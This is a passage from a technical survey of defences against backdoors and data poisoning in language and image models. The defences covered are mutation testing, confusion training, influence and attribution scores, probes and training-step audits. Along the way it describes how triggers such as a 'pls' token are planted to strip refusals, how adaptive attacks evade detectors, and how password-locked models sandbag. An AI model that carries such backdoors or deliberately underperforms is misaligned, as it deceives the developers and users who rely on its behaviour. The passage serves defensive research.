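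These results are good, but reading the undamaged model's activations often worked better. Another method in the same study measures how close an input's last-layer activations are to those of clean inputs with the same label. It scored above 0.99 on digits, traffic signs and faces with a square, but only 0.71 on the watermark. It was also much faster than mutation, taking 2.7 milliseconds per image on digits compared with 230. An ordinary classification took 1.5 milliseconds.

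### Planting a second backdoor to find the first

A defender who has never seen the attacker's trigger doesn't know what its prediction changes look like. BDMMT, the method of Wei and colleagues, gets round this by planting a backdoor of the defender's own. It makes no use of the original training data, and it works as follows:

1. Collect clean texts for the task and add a custom trigger to some of them, with the label the attacker is thought to want.
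2. Retrain the suspect model on these texts. If it already had a backdoor, it now has two.
3. Make 100 mutants of the retrained model.
4. Compute the vector of prediction changes for clean texts and for texts with the custom trigger.
5. Train a small neural network, the detector, to tell the two kinds of vector apart.
6. Compute the same vector for every new input and reject the input if the detector classifies it as triggered.

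The method depends on the attacker's backdoor responding to damage much as the defender's does. The defender doesn't know what sort of trigger to expect, so Wei and colleagues have her repeat the process with three kinds. One replaces characters with look-alikes from other alphabets, another adds a sentence containing three chosen words, and the third adds machine-written sentences. The system rejects an input if any of the three vectors looks triggered, so each input must pass through three retrained models and 300 mutants.

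Suppose there are only five mutants and the classifier rates film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives invented probabilities of "positive" for three reviews.

| Review | Original | Five mutants | Prediction changes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, mildly favourable | 0.86 | 0.70, 0.91, 0.52, 0.81, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.05, 0.34, 0.05, 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Negative, with the trigger | 0.99 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.96 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, 0.03 | 0.06 |
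| Clean, full of praise | 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.96, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.03, 0.00, 0.02 | 0.06 |

No probability falls below 0.5, so the label change rate is zero for all three reviews and can't distinguish them. A defender who flags any sum below 0.30 catches the triggered review and passes the mildly favourable one, but also flags the review full of praise, because clean inputs that are easy to classify can be robust too.

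A sum can also miss a backdoor. If the fourth mutant happens to have damage in the neurons that respond to the trigger, it correctly classifies the triggered review as negative, and the probability might drop to 0.05. The fourth change is then 0.94 and the sum 1.00, higher than for the mildly favourable review. A detector given the whole vector could still learn that four tiny changes and one large one are typical of a trigger. This may partly explain why the vector works better than a single threshold.

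Wei and colleagues tested the full system on film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). Each cell below gives the share of triggered inputs the system caught, followed by its false-positive rate.

| Attacker's trigger | IMDB | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 100% / 2.8% | 100% / 2.1% | 100% / 17.7% |
| Sentence with three chosen words | 89.4% / 4.3% | 93.4% / 4.6% | 92.0% / 9.7% |
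| Machine-written sentences | 96.6% / 1.8% | 98.0% / 3.7% | 100% / 6.5% |

Two of the three methods compared with BDMMT caught only about 5% of the poisoned inputs with three chosen words, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean inputs. The third, which searches for words that make a text less fluent, caught 95.5% of these poisoned inputs on IMDB, more than BDMMT, but also flagged 18.9% of the clean reviews.

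The better operator depended on the type of trigger, and the gap could be large. In preliminary tests on IMDB, neuron inversion caught 85% to 96% of the inputs with three chosen words, while Gaussian fuzzing caught only 26% to 36%. For machine-written sentences, fuzzing did better, catching 88% to 92% compared with 80% to 84% for inversion. Wei and colleagues used attacks they already knew to pick a different operator for each type of trigger. They then kept those choices for Yelp and AG News, so the strong results on those datasets can't come from tuning on the same data.

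It is less clear how well the method would work against a trigger the defender hadn't anticipated, because the attacker and the defender in these tests used closely related triggers. The attacker's sentence contained "movie", "dinner" and "computer", and the defender's contained "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". Both sides produced their machine-written sentences with the same type of generator at different settings.

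Style triggers are a somewhat harder test. The defender planted a backdoor that responded to poetic style, while the attacker's responded to the style of the Bible, song lyrics, Shakespeare or tweets. BDMMT caught 76% to 94% of the triggered inputs on AG News and 70% to 92% on SST-2, another set of film reviews. On a set of hateful and harmless posts, it caught 79% for the Bible, 53% for Shakespeare, 48% for lyrics and 21% for tweets. Wei and colleagues suspect that meaningless entries in that dataset lowered the detection rates.

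All these rates count only triggered inputs that the model misclassified and clean inputs that it classified correctly. That seems fair for a filter meant to stop harmful inputs. A bigger practical problem is that triggered inputs are presumably rare. If one review in 10,000 contained the three trigger words, a false-positive rate of 4.3% would mean about 430 false alarms for every triggered review.

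The defender also needs plenty of clean text. On IMDB, Wei and colleagues gave the defender 30% of the training set and all of the validation set, a total of 32,500 reviews.

### Confusion training

BDMMT screens inputs to a deployed model, but a developer with a suspect training set would rather find the poisoned examples before release. She could run each training example through the same mutants, but the model has already fitted the clean examples too, so it is probably confident about many of them, and confident clean inputs are the ones that mutation wrongly flags.

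A defender could instead disturb the training. One way is to remove examples and retrain, but this takes a lot of compute. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) propose confusion training, which adds deliberate errors to make the model forget nearly everything except the backdoor.

Take the stop signs with sticky notes that an attacker has labelled as speed limits. The defender has a trusted set of ordinary sign photographs with no notes on them. She trains a model on the suspect data in the normal way, then continues training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data, with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the trusted set, with a random wrong label on every picture. The quantity she minimises is

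L = [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1)·ℓ(mislabelled trusted batch)] / λ

where ℓ is the usual training loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the supplied label. The weight λ is greater than 2, so the mislabelled batch counts for more. At λ = 20, for example, it would have 95% of the weight.

An ordinary stop sign is now labelled as a yield sign at one step and a speed limit at another, so the model can no longer use its shape to predict a label. But no trusted photograph has a note on it, so nothing in the mislabelled batch contradicts the link between a note and a speed limit. The defender then runs the model on the whole suspect set and flags every example whose label it still predicts.

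The wrong labels have to change at every step, because the network could otherwise memorise them along with the suspect data. They also have to be wrong every time. With ten classes, a model that guessed at random would match the labels of 10% of the clean examples, and the defender would flag those examples. Training on labels that are always wrong pushes that rate below 10%. The defender doesn't have to label the trusted set by hand, because the backdoored model still classifies ordinary pictures well enough to supply the labels she wants to avoid.

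After each of several rounds, Qi and colleagues drop the suspect examples with the highest loss. These are mostly clean, so dropping them raises the poisoning rate in the remaining data and makes the backdoor easier to fit. They also look for the classes the attacker probably targeted and flag examples only in those.

The researchers tested the method against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign images, using the lowest poisoning rates they could find that still gave strong attacks. With 2,000 trusted images, the method caught at least 94% of the poisoned examples in every case, with false-positive rates of 3.5% or less. After they removed the flagged examples and retrained, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time.

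Scans that look for outliers among activations do poorly on the same tests. The table shows the share of poisoned images each method caught.

| Dataset and attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 59% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 1% | 0% | 78% | 96% |
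| CIFAR-10, adaptive blend | 52% | 0% | 90% | 96% |
| GTSRB, adaptive patch | 65% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| GTSRB, adaptive blend | 43% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

In the adaptive attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to some extra images but keeps their correct labels. The model then can't rely on the trigger alone, and the poisoned examples no longer form a clearly separate group.

Confusion training also worked on two larger datasets. In ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs, it caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned examples with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a set of 600,000 software files for training malware detectors, it caught at least 99.8% with a false-positive rate of 3%. The defender can clean the data with a small model and then train a large one on what remains. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet with an 11-million-parameter network and trained a network of about 150 million parameters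 on the result, and the backdoors didn't work in the larger network.

The main drawback of confusion training is that it needs a trusted set. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, it still caught at least 84% of the poison on CIFAR-10, but it wrongly flagged up to 21% of the clean images, or more than 10,000. Even with no poison in the data, it flagged 12.5%. The retrained models still classified about 92% of clean images correctly, so a developer with plenty of data might accept losing that many clean images. Confusion training also gave unstable results and often failed on two of the four types of network tested, apparently because they were harder to train.

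None of these tests involved text generation, where a "wrong label" has no obvious meaning. The developer with the 300 "pls" examples could pair trusted prompts with unrelated answers, but a chat model might still answer everyday instructions afterward, and she would then flag many clean examples. Zhao and colleagues' gradient scores avoid this problem, but they depend on which layer's gradients the defender uses. In two tests, gradients from the output layer separated poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly, but in one of those tests, gradients from the middle layers did no better than flagging the entire dataset.

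### Are planted links really sturdier?

A controlled experiment provides some of the best evidence that a poisoned model's answers are harder to disturb on triggered inputs than on clean ones. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) multiplied certain weights of a poisoned image classifier by 1.5, starting with the last layer and working backwards. As they scaled more layers, the model's confidence in its original answer fell for clean images but stayed nearly the same for triggered ones. In a model trained without poison, confidence fell at almost the same rate for both kinds of image. The trigger pattern alone therefore doesn't keep confidence steady, and the effect comes from what the poisoned model learned.

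Hou and colleagues built on *SCALE-UP* (2023), which multiplies the image's pixel values and leaves the model unchanged. Unlike weights, pixels have a maximum value, so brightening an image can turn so much of it white that a white trigger disappears.

Hou and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough scaling makes a backdoored model assign the attacker's target label to every input. On this account, a triggered image keeps its label because scaling pushes the model towards that label whatever the input. Clean images from the target class would then keep their labels too, so the test could wrongly flag them. A defender using this kind of test should therefore measure false positives separately for each class, since an average could hide many false alarms in one class.

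Wei and colleagues explain the sturdiness differently, arguing that a backdoor relies on a few neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, while a clean prediction draws on many. If a backdoor needs three particular neurons and each mutant alters 5% of all neurons, the chance that a mutant misses all three is 0.95³, or 86%. If it needs 30, the chance is 21%. Relying on few neurons therefore makes a backdoor more likely to survive sparse mutations, but a mutation that hits one of those neurons could disable it.

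Jin and colleagues repeated their test with dropout, which switches off neurons at random. The test still separated backdoored inputs from clean ones in the larger models, but not in the four-layer digit classifier, where the predicted labels of backdoored images changed as readily as those of clean images. In a small network, dropout is more likely to switch off the few neurons that carry a backdoor.

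An attacker can also deliberately make the trigger less dominant, as the adaptive attacks do. Qi and colleagues tested these attacks against STRIP, a method that overlays other images on an input and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught every image with a fixed patch but less than 1% of the images in either adaptive attack. They didn't test model mutation, but it also relies on the trigger being dominant, so it would probably do worse against these attacks too.

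Confusion training makes a weaker assumption, that a model can still fit the backdoor after it has forgotten the ordinary task. Qi and colleagues looked for attacks that violate this assumption. In one, the trigger makes the model label each image as the next class, so the model must recognise the true class to give the planted answer. Confusion training caught 86.6% of the poisoned examples in that attack. In another, the trigger is a rotation of the whole image, which adds no foreign pattern, and confusion training caught 83.6%. Retraining on the remaining data still cut the attack success rates to 5.7% and 7.2%, respectively.

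Language models provide a clearer exception. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, either because the prompt asks for it or because the model was trained to do so. A password-locked model, for example, is trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding small amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of sandbagging models raised scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise had a similar effect on both password-locked models. A classifier that used only the response to five samples of noise identified sandbagging in models outside its training data with an average accuracy of 96%.

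In this case, noise disrupted the planted behaviour before the model's ordinary ability. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) attributes this to noise disrupting the mechanism behind the poor performance while leaving the core abilities partly intact. A scan that treats behaviour as suspicious because it survives noise would therefore flag a password-locked model's ordinary ability and miss the planted behaviour.

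The kind of damage may partly explain the difference. Altering 5% of a model's neurons can miss a mechanism that occupies only a few, but adding noise to every weight can't. Jin and colleagues, however, added noise throughout the later layers of their image classifiers, and the backdoors mostly survived, so what the planted behaviour does may matter more. A typical backdoor adds a strong new link, whereas sandbagging suppresses an ability that the model already has, and the ability returns when the suppression weakens.

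The "pls" model has both elements. It is able to answer harmful requests but refuses them, and the trigger removes the refusals. If noise weakened the refusals first, the model would start to answer harmful requests without "pls", while its answers to requests with "pls" would hardly change, so the triggered requests would look robust, as BDMMT expects. If noise disrupted the response to "pls" first, the model would refuse the triggered requests again, and those would be the answers that changed. A developer could find out which happens by planting a similar backdoor in a copy of her own model before she relies on either pattern.

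*BackFlush* (2026) also uses planted backdoors on language models, but to judge a whole model instead of single inputs. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another faster than a clean model does. The defender pairs made-up triggers with malicious outputs and compares the suspect model's initial loss on these pairs with that of a clean baseline. If the suspect's loss is sufficiently lower, she treats it as backdoored. This is quick because she doesn't have to search the vocabulary for the real trigger. But a model without a backdoor might also assign malicious outputs a higher probability if it refuses less often than the baseline, so the result depends heavily on how closely the baseline matches the suspect model in other respects.

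## Finding the training examples that caused a behaviour

A developer who sees a model misbehave can use training data attribution to look for the examples that caused it. This method scores each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output. Suppose 300 poisoned examples have trained a model to give instructions for fraud when a request includes "pls". Those examples should score highest for such an answer, but the usual scoring methods often fail to rank them that way, partly because the examples cause the behaviour as a group.

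### Training again without one example

A training example's influence is how much the model's behaviour would change if training had left that example out. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) describes the direct way to measure this, called leave-one-out. The investigator trains a model on all the data and records its loss on one test input, then removes one training example, retrains from the same starting weights, and records the loss again. The increase in loss is the removed example's influence on the model's output for that input.

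They illustrate it with four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A straight line fitted to all four predicts that a 10 kg chair will be about 95 cm tall. Without the 3 kg chair, the line predicts 100 cm, so including that chair lowers the prediction by about 5 cm.

The developer with 3,000 examples would need 3,000 extra training runs, and even those wouldn't be enough, because training is partly random. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of runs needed per example grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, K and Søgaard found that leave-one-out scores from two rounds of training had a correlation of just 0.04 when only the random starting weights differed.

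### Influence functions and gradient tracing

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without any retraining. The score is

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

L is the loss. ∇L(train) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, a list with one number for every weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. ∇L(test) is the same list for the output under investigation. The ᵀ indicates a dot product between the two sides. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they move, which is large in directions where the loss curves little and small where it curves sharply.

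The formula comes from giving one example a small extra weight ε in training. To a first approximation, this shifts the weights at the minimum by −ε·H⁻¹∇L(train). The dot product of this shift with ∇L(test), divided by ε, gives the score, which is the change in test loss per unit of ε. A negative score means more weight on this example would make the bad answer more probable. Removing an example from a set of n corresponds to ε = −1/n.

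The formula's prediction can be close to the true change, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight is an estimate of some quantity, the loss is half the squared error, and the training data are nine measurements of 0 and one of 10. Training sets the estimate to the average, 1. The gradient for the outlier is 1 − 10 = −9 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the outlier lowers the estimate by 0.9, while retraining without it lowers the estimate by 1.

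The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. H may also have no inverse unless they add a small "damping" constant, and K and Søgaard found that small changes to this constant altered the scores a lot.

TracIn, the best-known form of gradient tracing, avoids H by following the training itself. In its ideal version, whenever a training step uses an example, the method credits that example with the resulting fall in the test loss. The practical version uses saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

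Σₜ ηₜ · ∇L(train; θₜ) · ∇L(test; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's weights at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and Σₜ sums over all checkpoints. The dot product of the gradients is positive when a step that makes the training answer more probable also makes the test answer more probable. A high TracIn score therefore suggests that the training example helped cause the test answer.

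### Why single-example scores can miss poison

In an invented case, 250 nearly identical poisoned examples give a backdoor an attack success rate of 95%. If an investigator removes any one of them and retrains, the model still learns the backdoor from the other 249, and the rate stays at 95%. Each poisoned example therefore has a leave-one-out influence of about zero, even though removing all 250 ends the behaviour. An unusual clean example with no near-copies could easily score higher than any of them.

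Even in simple models, the effect of removing one training example can be a poor guide to the effect of removing several. K and Søgaard give an example of a classifier whose boundary barely moves when one of two neighbouring points is removed but shifts completely when both are. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) reports that removing the two examples with the highest leave-one-out scores had less effect, on average, than removing only the top one. The retraining test in activation clustering avoids this problem by removing a whole cluster, but the defender needs a candidate cluster first.

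Influence functions handle groups somewhat better. They estimate the effect of slightly changing each example's weight and add up the results, so near-copies don't cancel each other out in the same way. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found, surprisingly, that these sums tracked the real effect of removing large, coherent groups, although they usually underestimated it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that a plain sum can't capture interactions among a group's members.

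The underestimate can also distort the ranking of examples, because it doesn't affect them all equally. The model learns the planted answer so well from the 250 copies that the loss on each becomes tiny, and so does the gradient. In a two-class classifier, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the supplied label. This factor is 0.001 for a poisoned example with p = 0.999, but 0.4 for a difficult clean example with p = 0.6, which is 400 times larger. The clean example can therefore outrank the poisoned one even if it has almost nothing to do with the test input.

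### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty and demonstrate it with a deliberately easy test. They trained classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Models trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while models trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 images caused that behaviour. Yet none of the standard scores consistently put zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest.

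The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applying this renormalisation to TracIn gives a score called GAS, which sums the cosine similarity between the training and test gradients over the checkpoints. With renormalisation, the five top-ranked training examples were consistently zeros for every type of score.

A comparison by K and Søgaard fits this explanation. They added a trigger to 100 handwritten zeros, relabelled them as ones, and checked whether each score rated these examples as more influential on triggered test images than clean ones. To reduce the instability, they averaged each score over 20 separately trained models. On MNIST, all the averaged scores found the poison. On CoMNIST, where the task was to tell handwritten As from Bs, only Grad-Cos and the two forms of TracIn did. Grad-Cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients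 in the finished model. Grad-Dot, which failed on CoMNIST, differs only in keeping the gradients' lengths.

So far the investigator has known which output to explain. Hammoudeh and Lowd also try to find the attack's target, the test input the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An ordinary input draws weakly on many training examples, while a target should draw strongly on an unusually large group. Their method, FIT, works as follows:

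1. Compute the GAS score of every training example for each input under examination.
2. For each input, subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that outliers can barely affect.
3. Rank the inputs by how large their κ-th highest score is, where κ is a small number the defender chooses. A single freak example then can't make an input look like a target.
4. For the top-ranked input, remove the training examples with extreme scores and retrain. Repeat until the model stops giving the planted answer.

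They tested it on four attacks. The last column gives the success rate before the defence.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise in speech recordings | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Pixel or noise pattern in photographs | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Target phrase in film reviews | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Clean-label poison aimed at one photograph | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

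The film review attack used only 50 poisoned texts among about 67,000, a rate of 0.07%, far below the rates at which activation clustering worked. False positives were also very rare. Cleaning reduced the overall attack success rate from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the photographs with a trigger. This effect on other triggered inputs is better evidence than the success rate on the examined input, which was always zero because the procedure doesn't stop until the planted answer has gone.

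FIT found the targets of three of the attacks almost perfectly and ranked the single photograph first about three-quarters of the time. When Hammoudeh and Lowd redesigned that attack to keep its GAS scores low, the target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28.

They expect the method to struggle if there are fewer poisoned examples than κ. They also expect it to struggle if poison makes up a large share of the data, such as the 10% in the "pls" example, because the poisoned examples are then too common to be outliers. FIT can't find a target that isn't among the inputs it examines, so someone would have to include a harmful request containing "pls".

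### Tracing backdoors in language models

The standard scores do very badly on backdoors in language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, and then traced the resulting bad answers back to the training data. In one set of tests the poison was openly harmful material, and in the other it planted a backdoor. The table shows what share of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned for Llama-2-7B. A random ranking would give 5%.

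| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| TracIn | 13.2% | 6.2% |
| LESS | 24.0% | 7.2% |
| RepT | 98.8% | 99.8% |

LESS is a gradient method built for fine-tuned language models. For harmful material, 90% of its ten highest-ranked choices were correct, compared with only 12% for the backdoor.

RepT, the study's own method, compares representations instead of changes to the weights. For each example, it joins two vectors from one layer: the representation of the prompt's last token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the answer's first token. The gradient shows how the representation would have to change to produce that answer. RepT then scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its joined vector and that of the bad output. It can also score individual tokens, which could help an investigator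 find the trigger.

The near-perfect results held for all three models, but they don't show that RepT measures influence. A training example and a prompt with the same trigger may have similar last-token representations even if the example didn't cause the model's answer to the prompt. That may not matter much to an investigator looking for poison, but it would matter if she wanted to know which examples to delete to change a behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. The surest check is to remove the flagged examples and retrain the model.

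### From a single answer to a concept

Tracing one answer can also lead an investigator to examples that only share its wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a badly behaved model how to get revenge on someone. Its answer recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. When they used influence functions to trace this answer, they were led to training material about legal terms, tax relief and food.

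Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on the test answer with the strength of a concept. Let v be a direction for the concept in some layer, such as "evil", and let a(test) be the model's activations at that layer. The concept's strength is the dot product f = v · a(test), and, with the same sign convention as before, the score becomes

−∇f(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

A positive score now means that giving the training example more weight would strengthen the concept. The investigator still has to run a test input through the model, but the exact words of the answer no longer determine the score. For the revenge question, this method identified material on slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all of it from the bad half of the training data.

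Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the retrained model was. Concept Influence outperformed influence functions on every dataset.

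Training on only the worst-ranked 10% to 20% of the data could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score near 1%, and training on the selected part gave one about ten times higher. This is good evidence that the rankings identify examples that cause the behaviour. However, half the data was bad, and an attacker would plant far less. The test also didn't include a trigger.

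### Screening data with persona vectors

Much cheaper scores can sometimes do nearly as well. In 2025, Runjin Chen and other researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. They used them to predict which fine-tuning data would strengthen a trait. Kowal and colleagues give the measure, called the projection difference, as

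v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is a training prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model gives before fine-tuning. Suppose a training answer scores 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 0.4. The difference is 2.6, so training on this example would push the model towards the trait. If the prompt asks for a villain's speech and the model's own answer already scores 2.9, the difference is only 0.1, and the example has little to teach it.

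Kowal and colleagues show that this measure follows from Concept Influence if you ignore the curvature H and how the activations depend on the weights. An even simpler score, which they call Vector Filter, leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v · a(x, y), so it would flag the villain's speech.

These shortcuts save a lot of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter and 142 seconds with the projection difference, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions and 1,170 for Concept Influence, which is no faster than the influence functions it improves on. The last two figures leave out the considerable work of computing the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with Vector Filter and about two weeks with Concept Influence.

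The shortcuts did well when the bad training data resembled the questions used to test the model, as with medical advice. They were much less reliable on the maths mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. Gradient methods probably did better on the maths mistakes because they measure how an example changes the weights.

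On real data, the simplest score, Vector Filter, worked best. OpenAssistant is a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

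Different methods often identify different examples as important. In the emergent misalignment tests, scores from the two gradient methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

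One clear advantage of projection differences against backdoors is that the developer computes them before the model has learned the trigger. An unpoisoned chat model treats "pls" as a casual "please", so its own answer y′ to a harmful request with "pls" should be a refusal, while the poisoned answer complies. All 300 poisoned examples should therefore stand out along a refusal direction, if the developer thinks to screen for refusal.

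### A behaviour traced through preference data

The most convincing case of tracing on a real model involves accidental contamination. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. The model was fine-tuned on worked examples, then trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt with an accepted and a rejected answer, and training makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The dataset has 378,341 such pairs. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them.

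Before this stage, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused most, but complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction such as "(no more than 50 words)". For some requests the rate was far higher. A request for a message spreading false information about a competitor succeeded 95% of the time with that ending and never without it. The formatting instruction works like a trigger, although an ordinary user might well type it.

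To trace the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri built a probe, which is a direction in the model's activations. They took 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the pre-DPO model, averaged the layer 20 activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The probe is the average of the 150 differences. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests too, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the probe seems to capture this particular behaviour.

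They then computed a similar difference for every pair in the training data, the accepted answer minus the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe. The top pairs contained requests for crude or insulting material, often with detailed instructions on style, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. The bottom pairs had the opposite pattern.

Finally, they changed the data and retrained. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, to 1.7%. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, adds that removing all pairs involving four of the twenty models that wrote the answers reduced the rate by 84%. So the contamination came partly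 from a few identifiable sources.

Swapping labels slightly lowered the model's scores on maths problems, and both interventions made it refuse a few more harmless requests. At the smallest number of removals, LESS and a language model that judged the toxicity of each answer did better than the probe.

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the language model judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers tried 8,000 requests, with and without formatting instructions, on both versions of the model, and sampled 100 answers each time. Another language model then had to grade all of these answers, about 3.2 million in total.

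Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours they hadn't specified. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs, using the same kinds of difference vector, and grouped the ones that matched. This found bold headings, longer replies to greetings, and greater compliance with harmful requests. But they had noticed the formatting trick by reading user prompts, and Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have found it again. A random sample of prompts would be even less likely to include a harmful request with a rare trigger.

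### Re-running the recorded training steps

Sometimes the question is whether the person who trained the model used the data they declared. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called proof-of-training-steps. After each training step, the trainer gives an auditor the weights from before and after the step, the batch of examples used, and settings such as the random seed. The auditor repeats the step and rejects it if the distance between her new weights and the trainer's exceeds a threshold. She sets the threshold from the small differences between honest repetitions of the same step.

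To save time, she updates only the last layer, which turns the model's final representation into scores for each possible next token. For a single step, this layer's update is the same as in full training, because its gradient is computed from the weights before the step. Over several steps, the other layers fall out of date, and detection became less reliable when the researchers checked up to four steps at once. Checking one step could be three times faster than training it.

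In fine-tuning tests on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, checking the last layer usually revealed undeclared poison once it made up about 10% of a batch. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the distance didn't change noticeably until half the batch was poisoned. This is a serious weakness because 10% was enough to give a refusal backdoor in that model an average success rate of 56%. Including a few more layers in the check mostly fixed this. The method also caught trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps.

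The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. The check also doesn't suit the common shortcut of fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, because that method leaves the last layer unchanged. Finally, the check detects only training that departs from the declared data. If a contractor supplied the 300 "pls" examples and the trainer declared them, every step would pass.

In return, the auditor doesn't have to know what the model may have learned. The scores that trace a behaviour require that knowledge because they start from a bad answer, a direction for a concept, or a set of prompts that already bring out the behaviour. Even FIT needs the target to be among the inputs it examines. These scores are therefore most useful after an incident, when the developer has "pls" in her logs, or when she already has a particular worry, such as lost refusals.

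## Poisoned concepts and false facts

In the "pls" case, all 300 poisoned examples contain the same word. A defender who doesn't know the word can still hope that it affects the model's activations in the same way each time. Other poisoned examples have no word or phrase in common, and it is less clear what a scan should then measure. There are three main cases:

- A concept trigger can be a whole subject. For example, a model might refuse to answer any question about ancient civilisations.
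- An attacker can tie a concept to a surface feature that has nothing to do with its meaning, such as a colour or a stray token. If the feature appears more often in training texts that involve the concept than in other texts, the model learns to expect the two together. In a batch of science fiction stories, for instance, people who meet friendly robots might always wear green.
- An implanted false fact comes out in answers to ordinary questions. An example is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

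### A subject as the trigger

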